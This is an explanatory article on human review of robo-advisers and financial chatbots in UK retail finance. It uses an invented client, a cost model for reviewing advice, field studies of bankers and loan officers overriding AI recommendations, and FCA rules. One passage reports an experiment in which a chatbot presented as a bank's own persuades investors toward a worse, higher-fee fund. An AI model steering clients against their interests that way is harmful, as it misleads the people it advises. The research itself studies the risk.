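# Human oversight of robo-advisers and chatbots in retail finance, and client acceptance of automated advice

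## How automated financial advice works and where people can intervene

Automated financial advice is advice about saving, investing or borrowing that software produces from information about a client, with little or no work by a human adviser on the individual case. The longest-established form is the robo-adviser, which uses an algorithm to turn a client's answers into a recommended or managed portfolio. Betterment, one of the first, launched in New York in 2010. Banks and investment firms have since added chatbots. Many people also ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about money, although these were not built or authorised as financial advisers.

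People remain involved in nearly all of these services. They write the questionnaires, choose the funds, check some recommendations and answer calls, and they can switch the system off. Their involvement might improve the advice, and it might also make clients more willing to follow it, but either effect can occur without the other. For example, a reassuring phone call can raise a client's confidence in a poor recommendation. A reviewer whom the client never meets can also correct a recommendation without changing the client's confidence in it.

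*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, reports that 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice from a human adviser. A survey of 5,026 UK adults for the same study found that 67% use AI for some purpose. Of those who had carried out at least one financial task, 16% used AI for it, mainly to get information or suggestions. About 26% trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. The 16% includes anyone who asked a chatbot to explain a pension term, so it does not show that more people get advice from AI than from human advisers.

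Cost partly explains the low take-up of advice. According to MoneyHelper, the UK's government-backed guidance service, advisers who charge a percentage typically take 1–3% of the sum at the start and 0.5–1% a year for ongoing advice. On £20,000, that is £200–£600 at the start, then £100–£200 a year.

### Types of service

Robo-advisers work in two ways, and the 2018 reviews behind the FCA's *Automated investment services* covered both. Three of the ten firms gave one-off automated advice, and their clients received a recommendation without dealing with a human adviser. The other seven offered automated discretionary management, in which the client gives the firm continuing responsibility to invest within agreed limits.

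A hybrid adviser combines an algorithm that runs the portfolio with a human adviser who talks to the client. The human may have no power to change the portfolio, and may spend the conversation on the client's goals or worries about a falling market.

An authorised firm's own chatbot, built into its app or website, might explain an account feature or help a customer draw up a budget. The firm is responsible for the service even when another company supplied the model. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the regulator's remit as Mills describes it, and few users realise that the formal routes to redress will not apply. They work from whatever facts the user mentions and may answer similar questions differently when the wording changes, whereas a typical robo-adviser asks everyone the same questions and applies fixed rules, so identical answers lead to identical portfolios.

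### From information to discretionary management

UK practice distinguishes kinds of financial help by how closely the help fits the individual and who makes the decision, not by the type of technology. Helen, an invented client, is 41, has £20,000 in a savings account and owes £6,000 on a credit card at 24% interest. Large cash holdings like hers are common. LBC's *Customers ‘to get more support to make informed decisions about their money’* reported an FCA figure of seven million adults who, in 2024, took no regulated advice and held £10,000 or more of investable assets entirely in cash.

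Information consists of facts, such as a fund's annual charge. Guidance relates those facts to Helen's decision. A provider giving guidance can explain how a stocks and shares ISA (a tax-free investment account) differs from a pension, but it cannot tell her which to choose, and she has no right to complain to the provider if her choice turns out badly.

Targeted support, a regulated service that began in April 2026, goes further than guidance by suggesting ready-made options to groups of similar consumers. Helen's bank could notice her spare cash and suggest an investment it also suggests to customers of her age in similar circumstances. The suggestion does not cover all her needs, and she still has to decide whether it suits her. Unlike someone using guidance, she can complain to the provider and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Nineteen firms had permission to offer targeted support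 by December 2026.

Personal advice is a recommendation to Helen as an individual, and it must be suitable, meaning that it fits her aims, finances, knowledge and tolerance for risk. It need not cover all her finances. The FCA's *PS26/27* (2026) contains final rules, in force from 2 June 2027, that make it easier for firms to advise on a single decision, such as investing a lump sum in an ISA. Under discretionary management, which must also meet the suitability test, the firm makes investment decisions for her without seeking her agreement to each trade.

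### One client's £20,000

Helen chooses a robo-adviser that recommends a portfolio and then manages it without asking her to approve each trade. The figures below are invented, but real services have failed at most of the points where this one does.

She begins with an online questionnaire about her income, savings, aims, investment experience and likely reaction to a loss. The most serious fault at this stage is failing to ask a necessary question. Some of the automated advice services in the FCA reviews did not gather enough information about customers' debts and outgoings, and some discretionary firms asked nothing about knowledge or experience because they thought their service suited everyone. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021) reported that US examiners found a similar weakness in some firms, which based their advice on just a few data points.

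If nobody asks Helen about debt, the software will treat all £20,000 as money to invest. Her card costs her about £1,440 a year in interest at 24%, a return that no ordinary portfolio can reliably earn. Helen could notice the problem if she knows that the debt matters. A reviewer could notice it only by asking what the form left out, because her answers contain no error. Many services also have a filter at this point that turns away clients whose needs they cannot meet. The filter could instead trigger an escalation, the transfer of a case from the automated system to a person, but only if the form asks about debt.

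The new UK rules leave firms more discretion over what customer information to consider. Wraight (2026) explained in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* that a firm advising on one decision must consider what is relevant to that advice, but need not review all of a customer's information or use a detailed questionnaire to assess attitude to risk. A shorter form should be cheaper to run and easier to finish, but someone at the firm has to recognise in advance that, for example, a credit card balance is relevant to an investment.

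Next the software turns Helen's answers into a risk score. Suppose it rates her willingness to take risk at 8 out of 10 and her capacity for loss (how much she could lose without real hardship) at 4. A rule that averages the two gives her a score of 6, while a more cautious rule that takes the lower figure gives her 4. If a score of 6 leads to a portfolio with 60% in shares and a score of 4 to one with 40%, then a 30% fall in shares, with bonds unchanged, costs her £3,600 under the averaging rule and £2,400 under the cautious one. Helen probably never learns that there was a choice of rule. A reviewer needs to see both ratings, not just the final 6, to question the result.

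This firm averages, so Helen's score of 6 puts her in a ready-made portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. People at the firm chose the portfolio's funds and decided which scores lead to it. A bad choice affects every client in the same band, and it may be deliberate. The SEC, the US securities regulator, warned that clients may suffer if a firm programs its robo-adviser to act on conflicts of interest that raise costs or lower quality. An extra charge of 0.3% would cost Helen £60 a year. She could find it by comparing fees with other services, but a reviewer checking her case against the firm's own rules would miss it because everything would match.

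The recommendation then appears on Helen's screen with its reasons, risks and charges. At this stage, she may misunderstand what she is buying. Most of the discretionary firms in the FCA sample had unclear disclosures, and some firms did not make clear whether they were giving advice or managing money at their discretion. Helen can ask about anything she doesn't understand. If the service has an adviser check each case, the adviser can still correct a mistake before any money moves.

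Helen consents when she accepts the recommendation, transfers the £20,000 and signs an agreement that lets the firm trade for her. The agreement is a standing permission, which means the client consents in advance to a system acting within set limits without asking each time. The regulator also found that, at some automated advice services, the final transaction differed from the recommended one and clients could disregard the advice without seeing a warning. Sometimes an adviser intervened without recording what had changed. Anyone who later investigated a complaint would have struggled to establish who had made the decision.

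The firm's software now buys £12,000 of share funds and £8,000 of bond funds. If an order fails or goes through twice, Helen can see the error in her account, and so can the staff who match orders against holdings.

Over the next year Helen's shares rise by 25% to £15,000 while her bonds stay at £8,000. Shares now make up 65% of her £23,000 portfolio, so she is taking more risk than she agreed to. The software rebalances the portfolio without asking her first, selling £1,200 of shares and buying bonds with the proceeds to restore the 60:40 split.

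Faults in this kind of continuous work can last for years, as they did at Betterment. The firm offered to sell investments that had fallen in value and reinvest the money in similar assets, so that clients could use the losses to reduce their tax. It had promised to check accounts daily. The trade publication Financial Planning reported that the software checked only on alternate days from January 2016 to April 2019, which cost clients an estimated $1.9 million in tax benefits. A separate coding error, which began in April 2016, turned this service off for at least 150 accounts whose owners had turned it on, according to the trade publication Financial Advisor. The SEC found that undisclosed changes, a programming constraint and coding errors had together affected more than 25,000 accounts and lost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Clients whose settings showed the service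 as on had little chance of noticing, so detecting the faults depended on people with access to the code and the trading records.

At the annual review the firm asks Helen whether anything has changed. She now hopes to buy a flat within eighteen months, so a portfolio with 60% in shares is a poor place for her deposit. The firm will learn of her plan only if it asks and she replies. Most of the discretionary firms in the 2018 sample could not show that they held adequate, up-to-date information about their clients. According to National Law Review, the current rules require a review at least once a year where a firm gives ongoing advice on most investments. COVER's *FCA limited scope advice to launch in 2027* (2026) reported that periodic reviews will replace that requirement from June 2027, and that firms will set the interval according to clients' needs. A client like Helen, whose plans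 change between reviews, may then have to tell the firm herself.

### Where the person stands

A human is in the loop if they must approve a recommendation or action before it takes effect, like an adviser who has to release Helen's recommendation. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while they monitor it and can step in, like the staff who watch the rebalancing software.

Mills divides the range more finely, into five roles, using a scale that draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. The role names refer to the human, who may be a client or an employee of the firm. An agent here is an AI system that can act, such as by moving money, as well as produce text.

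| Human role | Division of work | Financial example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | An adviser uses AI to summarise notes on a client's circumstances |
| Collaborator | The person and AI plan and act together | A customer and a chatbot build a savings plan step by step |
| Consultant | AI recommends and the person decides | AI compares products across the market, and an adviser directs the work and signs off |
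| Approver | AI prepares actions and the person authorises them | An agent carries out a switch between savings accounts, and the customer authorises each step |
| Observer | AI acts within agreed limits and the person monitors | An agent manages balances and bill payments across providers while the customer watches the results |

The consultant role is the least clearly defined of the five. In the table, the person decides, but elsewhere Mills describes the AI as leading while the human gives guidance, as when a system builds a switching plan and asks for preferences. Stating a preference does not necessarily mean approving the plan, so a firm that uses the term needs to specify which version it means.

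Helen was an approver when she accepted the recommendation and became an observer once the firm began to trade for her. Robo-advisers therefore put clients in something close to the observer's position long before AI agents existed. Agents let clients delegate a wider range of tasks. The US investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own agents, which can carry out trading strategies based on criteria the customer has set.

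Assigning someone to oversee a system does not guarantee that they check its output. Mills expects firms to vary human control with risk, from approval before an action, to supervision while a process runs, to review only of exceptions. Routine tasks that are easy to reverse would need less human attention than those with large consequences. But reviewers may have too many cases or too little information, or rely too readily on the system's output. Mills therefore wants firms to specify the reviewer's task, what the reviewer sees, when they can intervene, and how they record a challenge or pass a case on.

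### Overrides by reviewers, clients and firms

An override is a decision to change or reject what the system recommends. A reviewer at the firm might see Helen's low capacity for loss and reduce the recommended proportion of shares in her portfolio from 60% to 40% before she receives the recommendation. That changes one case, and the firm can learn from it only if the reviewer records the reason.

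Helen can also override the system herself. She might insist on more shares, refuse the recommendation, or sell everything during a market fall. The software cannot easily distinguish a choice based on something the questionnaire missed from a reaction to a bad week.

A firm can override its automated advice by halting the whole system. In 2019 an Australian licensee voluntarily shut down its digital advice tools after the national regulator, ASIC, sampled advice files from two providers, Plenty Wealth and Lime Wealth. *Robo-advice not quite right* (Ormsby, 2019) reported that ASIC was concerned about how thoroughly the tools had inquired into clients' objectives, finances and needs. Correcting clients' files one at a time would have left the same questionnaire in place for the next client. A halt protects people who have not yet received advice, but it does not correct the advice already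 given. In a discretionary service, it also stops rebalancing for existing clients until someone at the firm takes over.

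## What changes when a professional reviews the advice before the client sees it

A professional who reviews a recommendation before the client sees it can catch a mistake before it costs the client money. The reviewer can also replace sound advice with something worse, and every review adds labor costs. Whether review improves the advice depends on how often the system is wrong and how the reviewer handles both its right and wrong recommendations. Clients may also respond differently when they know a professional was involved, regardless of whether the professional changed the advice.

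### Every case, a sample or flagged cases

If a professional must approve every recommendation, each client has at least some chance of having a mistake corrected. But the volume of recommendations makes mistakes harder to catch. When a system works reasonably well, most recommendations are sound, and a reviewer who has just approved fifty similar portfolios has little reason to expect a fault in the next one.

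Reviewing a random sample protects few clients directly, but it can expose a fault that affects many. Suppose a coding error affects one recommendation in 50, and a reviewer who sees an affected case notices the error half the time. Reviewing 100 cases has a 63% chance of revealing the error. If the error affects only one recommendation in 1,000, the chance falls to about 5%. A firm that samples before release can hold back the remaining cases while it investigates.

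Under flagged review, a person sees only the cases that meet a rule, such as a wide gap between a client's willingness to take risk and capacity for loss. The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. That is a reason to have reviewers look at ambiguous cases first. But no rule would flag Helen's credit card debt, because her questionnaire had no question about it. A firm can catch some of these omissions by also reviewing a sample of unflagged cases, provided the reviewer looks beyond the questionnaire.

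### When review is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the good a reviewer does with the harm and the expense. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, and c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one. Each correction saves the client L, the loss from following wrong advice, so the expected saving per case is p·c·L. The chance that a recommendation is sound is 1 − p. If the reviewer spoils sound advice with probability h, and spoiled advice also costs the client L, the expected harm is (1 − p)·h·L. Each review also costs k. Review therefore pays when

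p·c·L > (1 − p)·h·L + k

In this example with invented figures, L is £5,000, roughly the interest Helen would pay on her card over three and a half years. The reviewer corrects half of all wrong recommendations (c = 50%), spoils one sound recommendation in 100 (h = 1%) and costs £30 a case.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Saved by corrections | Lost through spoiled advice | Cost of review | Net result per case |
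|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £50 | £49 | £30 | −£29 |
| 20% | £500 | £40 | £30 | +£430 |

Professional review breaks even when about 3.1% of the advice is wrong. At 2%, the harm from reviewers changing correct advice for the worse cancels almost all the benefit of their corrections, so review would gain only £1 a case even if it were free.

On the same figures, a firm can gain more by reviewing only the cases its software flags. Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 cases, and 20% of the recommendations in those 100 are wrong, compared with 2% in the other 900. Reviewing all 1,000 cases gains £16,900, while reviewing only the flagged ones gains £43,000. The second policy leaves 18 of the 38 wrong recommendations unchecked, but a reviewer who went through the other 900 cases would correct about nine of those 18 errors and spoil about nine sound recommendations.

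These results depend heavily on c and h, which vary with both the reviewer and the working conditions. If the reviewer sees only Helen's form, c is zero for the missing debt. Review would then lose £70 a case even if 20% of recommendations had that fault.

### What bankers did to an AI's recommendations

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested professional review of automated advice at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans, which can pay more than other fixed-income investments but lose money when a borrower defaults. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans to predict default from seven facts, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. On loans not used in training, it predicted correctly 73% of the time.

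In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, drawn at random from a set of 24. They judged each loan alone, then again after seeing the AI's risk rating. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation on whether to invest, so that the bankers would not simply accept it. The bankers made the final decision, and each could earn €10 for a correct recommendation among two that the researchers picked at random.

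The AI's rating influenced the bankers. Their agreement with the AI's recommendation, which they had not seen, rose from about 59% to 70%, though they still departed from it in 30% of the 270 final recommendations. The reviewed advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's own. If review made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 23% of the time (p = 0.23), so the researchers concluded that the bankers had not compromised the quality of the advice.

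The reported figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the bankers helped and harmed. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so every override either corrected a mistake or created one. The bankers overrode 30% of the recommendations and accuracy fell by a net 3 points, which implies about 36 corrections and 45 new mistakes. If the AI was wrong on about 30% of these loans, the bankers corrected about 45% of its errors and overrode about 24% of its correct recommendations. With those rates in the review rule, and the same £5,000 loss and £30 cost as before, review would save money only if more than about 35% of the advice were wrong.

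This was a hard test for the bankers. They worked from the same seven facts as the AI and could not speak to the borrower. They judged ten loans twice in about ten minutes, or about half a minute per judgement. An adviser who can telephone a client is much more likely to learn something that the software lacks.

A non-significant result also does not show that review was harmless. The reported difference and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points worse to about 2 points better. A loss of 8 points would mean eight more wrong recommendations in every hundred, which few firms would knowingly accept. With 27 bankers and 24 loans, the researchers could not rule out a loss of that size.

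### What customers did with the reviewed advice

In the second stage, research assistants approached customers in two of the bank's branches in October and November 2021. Yang and colleagues analysed the decisions of 130 people. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and they decided once without advice and again after receiving it. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision for at least a tenth of the participants, so a decision could affect what a participant was paid.

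The experiment randomly assigned customers to three groups. One group received the AI's advice, described as coming from an AI. Another received the reviewed advice, described as coming from a bank manager who had worked with an AI and made the final decision. The "human-only" group received the same reviewed advice, but the description left out the AI. This condition tests whether customers value the combination of banker and machine, but it does not test advice that a banker produced alone.

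Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. For riskier loans the difference was 21.3 points. For safer loans it was 9.4 points and not statistically significant. Customers in the human-only group followed the advice about as often as those who knew that the banker had used an AI. Hiding the AI therefore did not weaken the effect, which suggests that customers were not responding to the promise of two advisers with complementary skills.

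The banker-and-AI group also earned more, by an estimated 44.92%. The researchers calculated this from the logarithm of each payoff, so it is not the increase in the average customer's earnings in euros. The logarithm gives great weight to avoiding a total loss, so keeping €100 instead of losing it counts more than five times as much as turning €100 into €231, the best payoff available. The banker's involvement helped customers compared with those advised by the AI alone, but there is no sign that the advice made customers as a whole better off than their own first choices. Across all three groups, the average potential payoff fell from about €115 before the advice to €111 after it.

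For the second stage, the researchers chose ten of the 24 loans and gave customers the bankers' most common answer on each. Seven of the AI's ten recommendations were right, and so were seven of the reviewed ones. The bankers' most common answers differed from the AI's on two loans, correcting its advice on one and introducing an error on the other. About eleven bankers had assessed each loan, although customers were told of only one. Using the most common answer smoothed out some individual mistakes, whereas a real client would usually get one adviser's judgement.

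### Why the banker's involvement mattered

The field experiment does not show why customers responded to the banker, because the descriptions differed in more than the banker's presence. Customers in the banker-and-AI group also read that the manager's pay gave no incentive to mislead them, a reassurance the AI-only group did not receive.

Yang and colleagues removed that difference in an online experiment in 2024. They recruited 100 German-speaking participants and analysed data from 87. Everyone saw the same ten loans with the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants learned either that the advice came from an AI alone or that a bank adviser with access to the AI had made the final recommendation. The adviser's involvement raised compliance by 7.1 points. That is less than half the field estimate, though the samples were too small to establish that the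 two effects differ.

Participants' expectations of better advice did not explain the result well. Before learning who would advise them, they expected an AI to be right 69% of the time, a banker 65%, and a banker with an AI 76%. But these expectations did not predict whether they followed the advice, and controlling for them barely changed the effect of the adviser's involvement.

Emotional trust, measured by how comfortable participants felt relying on the adviser, was a more plausible explanation. Among people who were unsure of their own choices, the banker's involvement raised emotional trust, and those with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. This fits the field result that the banker mattered most for risky loans.

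Emotental trust is only part of the explanation. When the researchers accounted for it, the estimated effect of the adviser's involvement fell only from 7.1 to 5.9 points. Participants also reported their trust after making their decisions, so some may have come to feel comfortable with an adviser because they had followed the advice. The questions about the adviser's competence were too inconsistent with one another to measure it well, so the experiment is weak evidence against competence as a cause.

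### A human label on bad advice

If clients follow reviewed advice because it feels more comfortable, they should follow it more readily whether or not it is right. If the 15.5-point increase applied equally to good and bad recommendations, and the advice were right 70% of the time, a banker's involvement would lead to about 11 more sound decisions per 100 and about five more unsound ones. If the advice were right only 40% of the time, it would lead to about six more sound decisions and nine more unsound ones.

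The field experiment could not test this properly. The two groups received the same rating and recommendation on only four loans. The estimate of 15.5 points effectively rests on those four, because the statistical model compares customers who received identical advice. All four recommendations were right. Borrowers repaid the two loans that the advice favoured and defaulted on the two that it warned against, so following the advice more closely was bound to help. Yang and colleagues warn that a human in the loop may encourage clients to follow advice more than its accuracy justifies, which could leave them worse off when the advice is poor.

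People can persuade investors to make worse choices. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants a choice between two funds that tracked the same index. Given the amount each participant had decided to invest, one fund was always the worse choice because of its fees. Some participants exchanged messages with a lay adviser who earned a commission if the participant chose a particular fund. Advisers paid to promote the worse fund significantly reduced the share of investors who chose the better one. A chatbot presented as the bank's own reduced it by a further 13.6 percentage points. The experiment shows that having a human adviser does not protect the client when the adviser has the wrong incentive. It does not measure the effect of a reviewer's name on bad advice, because these advisers were arguing for a product rather than approving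 an AI's draft.

A firm that adds a reviewer could therefore see clients accept more of its recommendations and wrongly conclude that the advice has improved. To find out whether the advice is better, the firm would have to compare the quality of reviewed and unreviewed recommendations.

### Errors that reviewers introduce

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a much larger number of real decisions, about 18,500 loans that a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, approved in 2024. An AI recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then met the applicant online, usually for about 30 minutes, and made the final decision. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved.

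The researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. Officers did better than the AI in 52% of cases, and the median difference was close to zero. The average difference was a loss of about 0.5% of the amount lent, because a minority of decisions went very badly. Even after the researchers capped the most extreme results, the worst decisions cost 27% of the amount lent, while the best gained 11%.

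The review rule treats spoiling a correct recommendation and leaving a wrong one uncorrected as equal losses. At this lender, the officers' harmful decisions were larger than their helpful ones, so they could be right more often than wrong and still reduce profit on average. A firm with similar results would need to assign a higher loss to spoiled advice than to uncorrected errors.

The comparison needs care because the estimate for the AI assumes that borrowers would have repaid in the same proportion on its terms. The data also leave out applications that officers refused, so they miss any losses officers prevented by turning down loans the AI favoured. Most importantly, a lender's profit is different from a customer's interest. Other lending evidence is more favourable to human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Costello, Down and Mehta, who ran a field experiment with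 firms that extend trade credit to their customers. On average, lenders with more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation reduced credit risk more.

Financial advisers have mistaken beliefs of their own. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), cited by Greubel and colleagues, indicate that advisers may put their own money into the costly products they recommend. Such an adviser would approve an expensive fund because they believe it is a good choice, so removing commissions would not solve the problem.

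Advisers' personal tastes can affect their recommendations too. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, surveyed 190 professional advisers at private banks in Western Europe. Advisers who held more shares tended to have clients who held more shares. A difference of one standard deviation in the adviser's own holding was associated with a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in the clients'. This link weakened with age and experience, and it might partly reflect clients choosing advisers who think as they do. To separate these explanations, the researchers also asked every adviser to choose from seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. In this exercise, the advisers' own holdings mainly affected their readiness to recommend the riskiest portfolios.

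The researchers gave the same cases to ChatGPT and Gemini, which chose safer portfolios than the human advisers. The humans averaged 3.68 on the seven-step scale. When the prompt contained no details about a human adviser, ChatGPT averaged 0.19 steps lower and Gemini 1.15 steps lower. Each step down reduces the expected return by about one percentage point a year, which adds up over a long period. Baeckström and Matkovskyy therefore propose letting an AI draft the recommendation and a human override it.

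Their experiment only partly supports that design. It did not establish which of the seven portfolios was right for a given client, so an adviser who raised the risk in a cautious draft might be correcting the model or acting on a personal preference for shares. The cautious draft could well be better for Helen, whose capacity for loss is low. Two reviewers with different portfolios of their own might also give her different advice on the same facts.

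### Accepting the system's output too readily

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly. It lowers c in the review rule because the reviewer lets through errors that a careful check would have caught. It can also lead people to accept a wrong output when they would have reached the right answer on their own.

Some of the closest evidence comes from debt cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment on the checks that precede a default judgment, which a court can give against a debtor who does not respond to a claim. One check was to establish when the debtor last paid and whether the legal time limit for the claim had passed. People working alone got this right 78% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with AI assistance 88%. Assisted reviewers were more accurate than the AI on six of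 the seven checks, by one to three percentage points, and less accurate on the other, by 91% to 93%.

Reviewers clearly did better with the AI's help, and on most checks they also did slightly better than the AI alone. But when the AI was wrong, assisted reviewers tended to reach the right answer slightly less often than people who had not seen its recommendation. The AI's help outweighed this effect in this task, but the effect would matter more in a service that relies on the reviewer specifically to catch the system's mistakes.

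Research outside finance helps to explain when this happens. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of pathologists' work, medical experts reversed their initial judgement to match the AI in 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments. They abandoned a wrong answer for a right one in 29 of these cases, and a right answer for a wrong one in 38. The harmful reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

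Professional reviewers may be less prone to automation bias than some experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were unfamiliar with it. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. The bankers in the German study fit that pattern. They had money at stake and departed from the AI in 30% of cases.

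Professionals can also reject advice too often. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job, some with recommendations from an AI. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. In practice, they earned no more than participants who had no AI.

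The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does at least as well as the human alternative. Despite this aversion, a version of the AI that favoured men and Germans shifted participants' choices in the same direction, and they were just as likely to follow it as a version designed to be fair. They also overrode the fair version partly to suit their own preferences. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is catching the right errors.

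### What a reviewer needs

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) sets out a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The checklist calls for reviewers with enough time, information, authority, competence and independence to exercise real judgement. It is written for public institutions, but a financial firm faces the same practical problems if it wants useful reviews, whether or not the law requires them.

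A shorter review costs less, but it can give a worse overall result if it catches fewer errors. In the earlier illustration, a 30-minute review cost £30 and caught half of all errors. Suppose a ten-minute review costs £10, catches only a fifth, and spoils sound advice just as often. Where 20% of the advice is wrong, the short review gains £150 a case and the longer one gains £430. Where 2% is wrong, the short review loses £39 a case and the longer one loses £29.

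Reviewers' workload matters as well as the time they have for each case. At the Chinese lender, Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value during peak hours and in the half-hour before dinner. Fatigue had a fairly small effect. Difficult cases, such as borrowers with loans elsewhere or businesses in an industry the officer did not know, caused more trouble. A firm could limit daily caseloads and match difficult cases to reviewers with relevant experience.

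A reviewer also needs information that the system lacks, since rereading the same facts may add only noise. The Chinese loan officers contributed more when they noted what they had learned in conversation, such as a relative's willingness to help with repayments or the reason for an old lawsuit. In Helen's case, the equivalent would be a short call to ask about debts and plans for the money.

The order in which a reviewer sees information may also matter. The German bankers recorded their own judgement before they saw the AI's rating, and they never saw its final recommendation. Both steps make passive acceptance harder. Yang and colleagues did not compare them with an ordinary screen that shows the recommendation first, so their value is unproven. Having reviewers first make a judgement without the AI also adds time to each case.

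Reviewers need the authority to reject advice in practice as well as in their job description. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports an experiment in which managers gave lower bonuses to workers who departed from an AI's advice, even when the workers' own judgement led to a better outcome. A reviewer who expects that response has a reason to approve everything. DLA Piper points to a subtler form of this pressure, in which reviewers have to justify disagreement more fully than agreement. Asking for a brief reason in both cases would remove the imbalance but add work.

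Sales targets can push reviewers the other way. Officers at the Chinese lender reduced profit more when they lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse when they had personal connections to borrowers. In July 2024 the lender began to explicitly consider defaults when it judged officers' performance. Most of these incentive problems then shrank, and officers made better use of what they learned from applicants. However, the harm from complexity and fatigue grew, perhaps because the new policy demanded more thought.

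Finally, the firm needs a record of disagreements that includes the original recommendation, the reviewer's decision, the reason and, where possible, the result. Without one, an adviser can repeat the same mistaken override for years. Participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues could not tell whether their decisions had been right, so they asked for this kind of feedback. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

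An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. DLA Piper notes that almost no overrides may mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers rely on it too much, while a high rate may mean that the system is poor, the training is inadequate or the screen is confusing. Even a modest rate can be misleading. In the illustration where 2% of the advice is wrong, the reviewer overrides about 20 of every 1,000 recommendations, and about half of those overrides are mistakes.

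To learn c and h, a firm has to check approvals as well as overrides, because an error the reviewer missed is recorded as an agreement. With loans, repayment or default eventually shows whether the decision was sound. Portfolios are harder to judge, because a suitable one can lose money in a bad year and an unsuitable one can do well. The firm can instead have a second reviewer, who does not know what the first decided, judge a sample of cases against the client's circumstances. It can also mix in test cases, some with known faults and some known to be sound, and count how many of each the reviewer changes.

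## What the law requires of firms

UK law lets a firm send a client an automated recommendation without anyone checking it first, but the firm is still responsible for the result. The FCA regulates advice as an activity, so an authorised firm owes a client the same duties whether a person, an algorithm or a chatbot produces the recommendation. The firm decides how much human checking it needs to meet those duties.

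These answers apply only to the UK. *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's commentary, places the FCA between the EU, which has detailed legislation in its AI Act, and the United States, which is somewhat more permissive. The FCA plans to rely on its existing rules rather than introduce extra regulations for AI.

### Whether a person must approve each recommendation

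Personal advice must be suitable, and the FCA's rulebook has separate provisions for advice on investments, mortgages and debts. Helen's case involves investments and debts.

The Consumer Duty applies more broadly and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must design products that meet customers' needs and offer fair value, communicate in a way that meets their information needs, and provide the support they need. A firm can use human approval to help meet these duties or rely on other controls, such as testing the software before release and monitoring the results.

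On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI, including 20 short case studies. The examples create no new requirements and do not prescribe a single model of oversight, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They cover AI that a firm builds itself, buys from a supplier or gives to staff to support their decisions.

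One theme is testing whether the service works for different kinds of customer. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had assumed their AI's output was clear without checking whether different groups understood it. Another firm used AI to refine its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before adopting it.

Tests like these can find faults that case-by-case approval would miss, such as the questionnaire's failure to ask about Helen's debt. If the firm put invented customers through the questionnaire, some with expensive debts, it would find that the software recommended investing to all of them.

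The FCA also warned firms not to rely too heavily on a human in the loop. According to Mondaq, if people have to step in to prevent poor outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or how it is used. This advice fits the evidence from the German bank and the Chinese lender, where reviewers corrected some errors but introduced others. Each firm still has to decide how many cases to review and how closely.

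### Whether a client can insist on a person

The Consumer Duty requires firms to give clients support that meets their needs, but clients have no general right under it to deal with a person. Mills expects that firms may still need people to handle complex or sensitive matters. A firm could therefore breach the duty by leaving a recently bereaved client to argue with a chatbot, but probably would not by using one to answer a simple question about fees. Helen may have separate rights under data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office supervises.

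In its October examples, the FCA encourages firms to decide in advance when a case should go to a person. One firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA also gave examples of poor practice, such as excluding vulnerable customers by default and launching automated services without enough testing.

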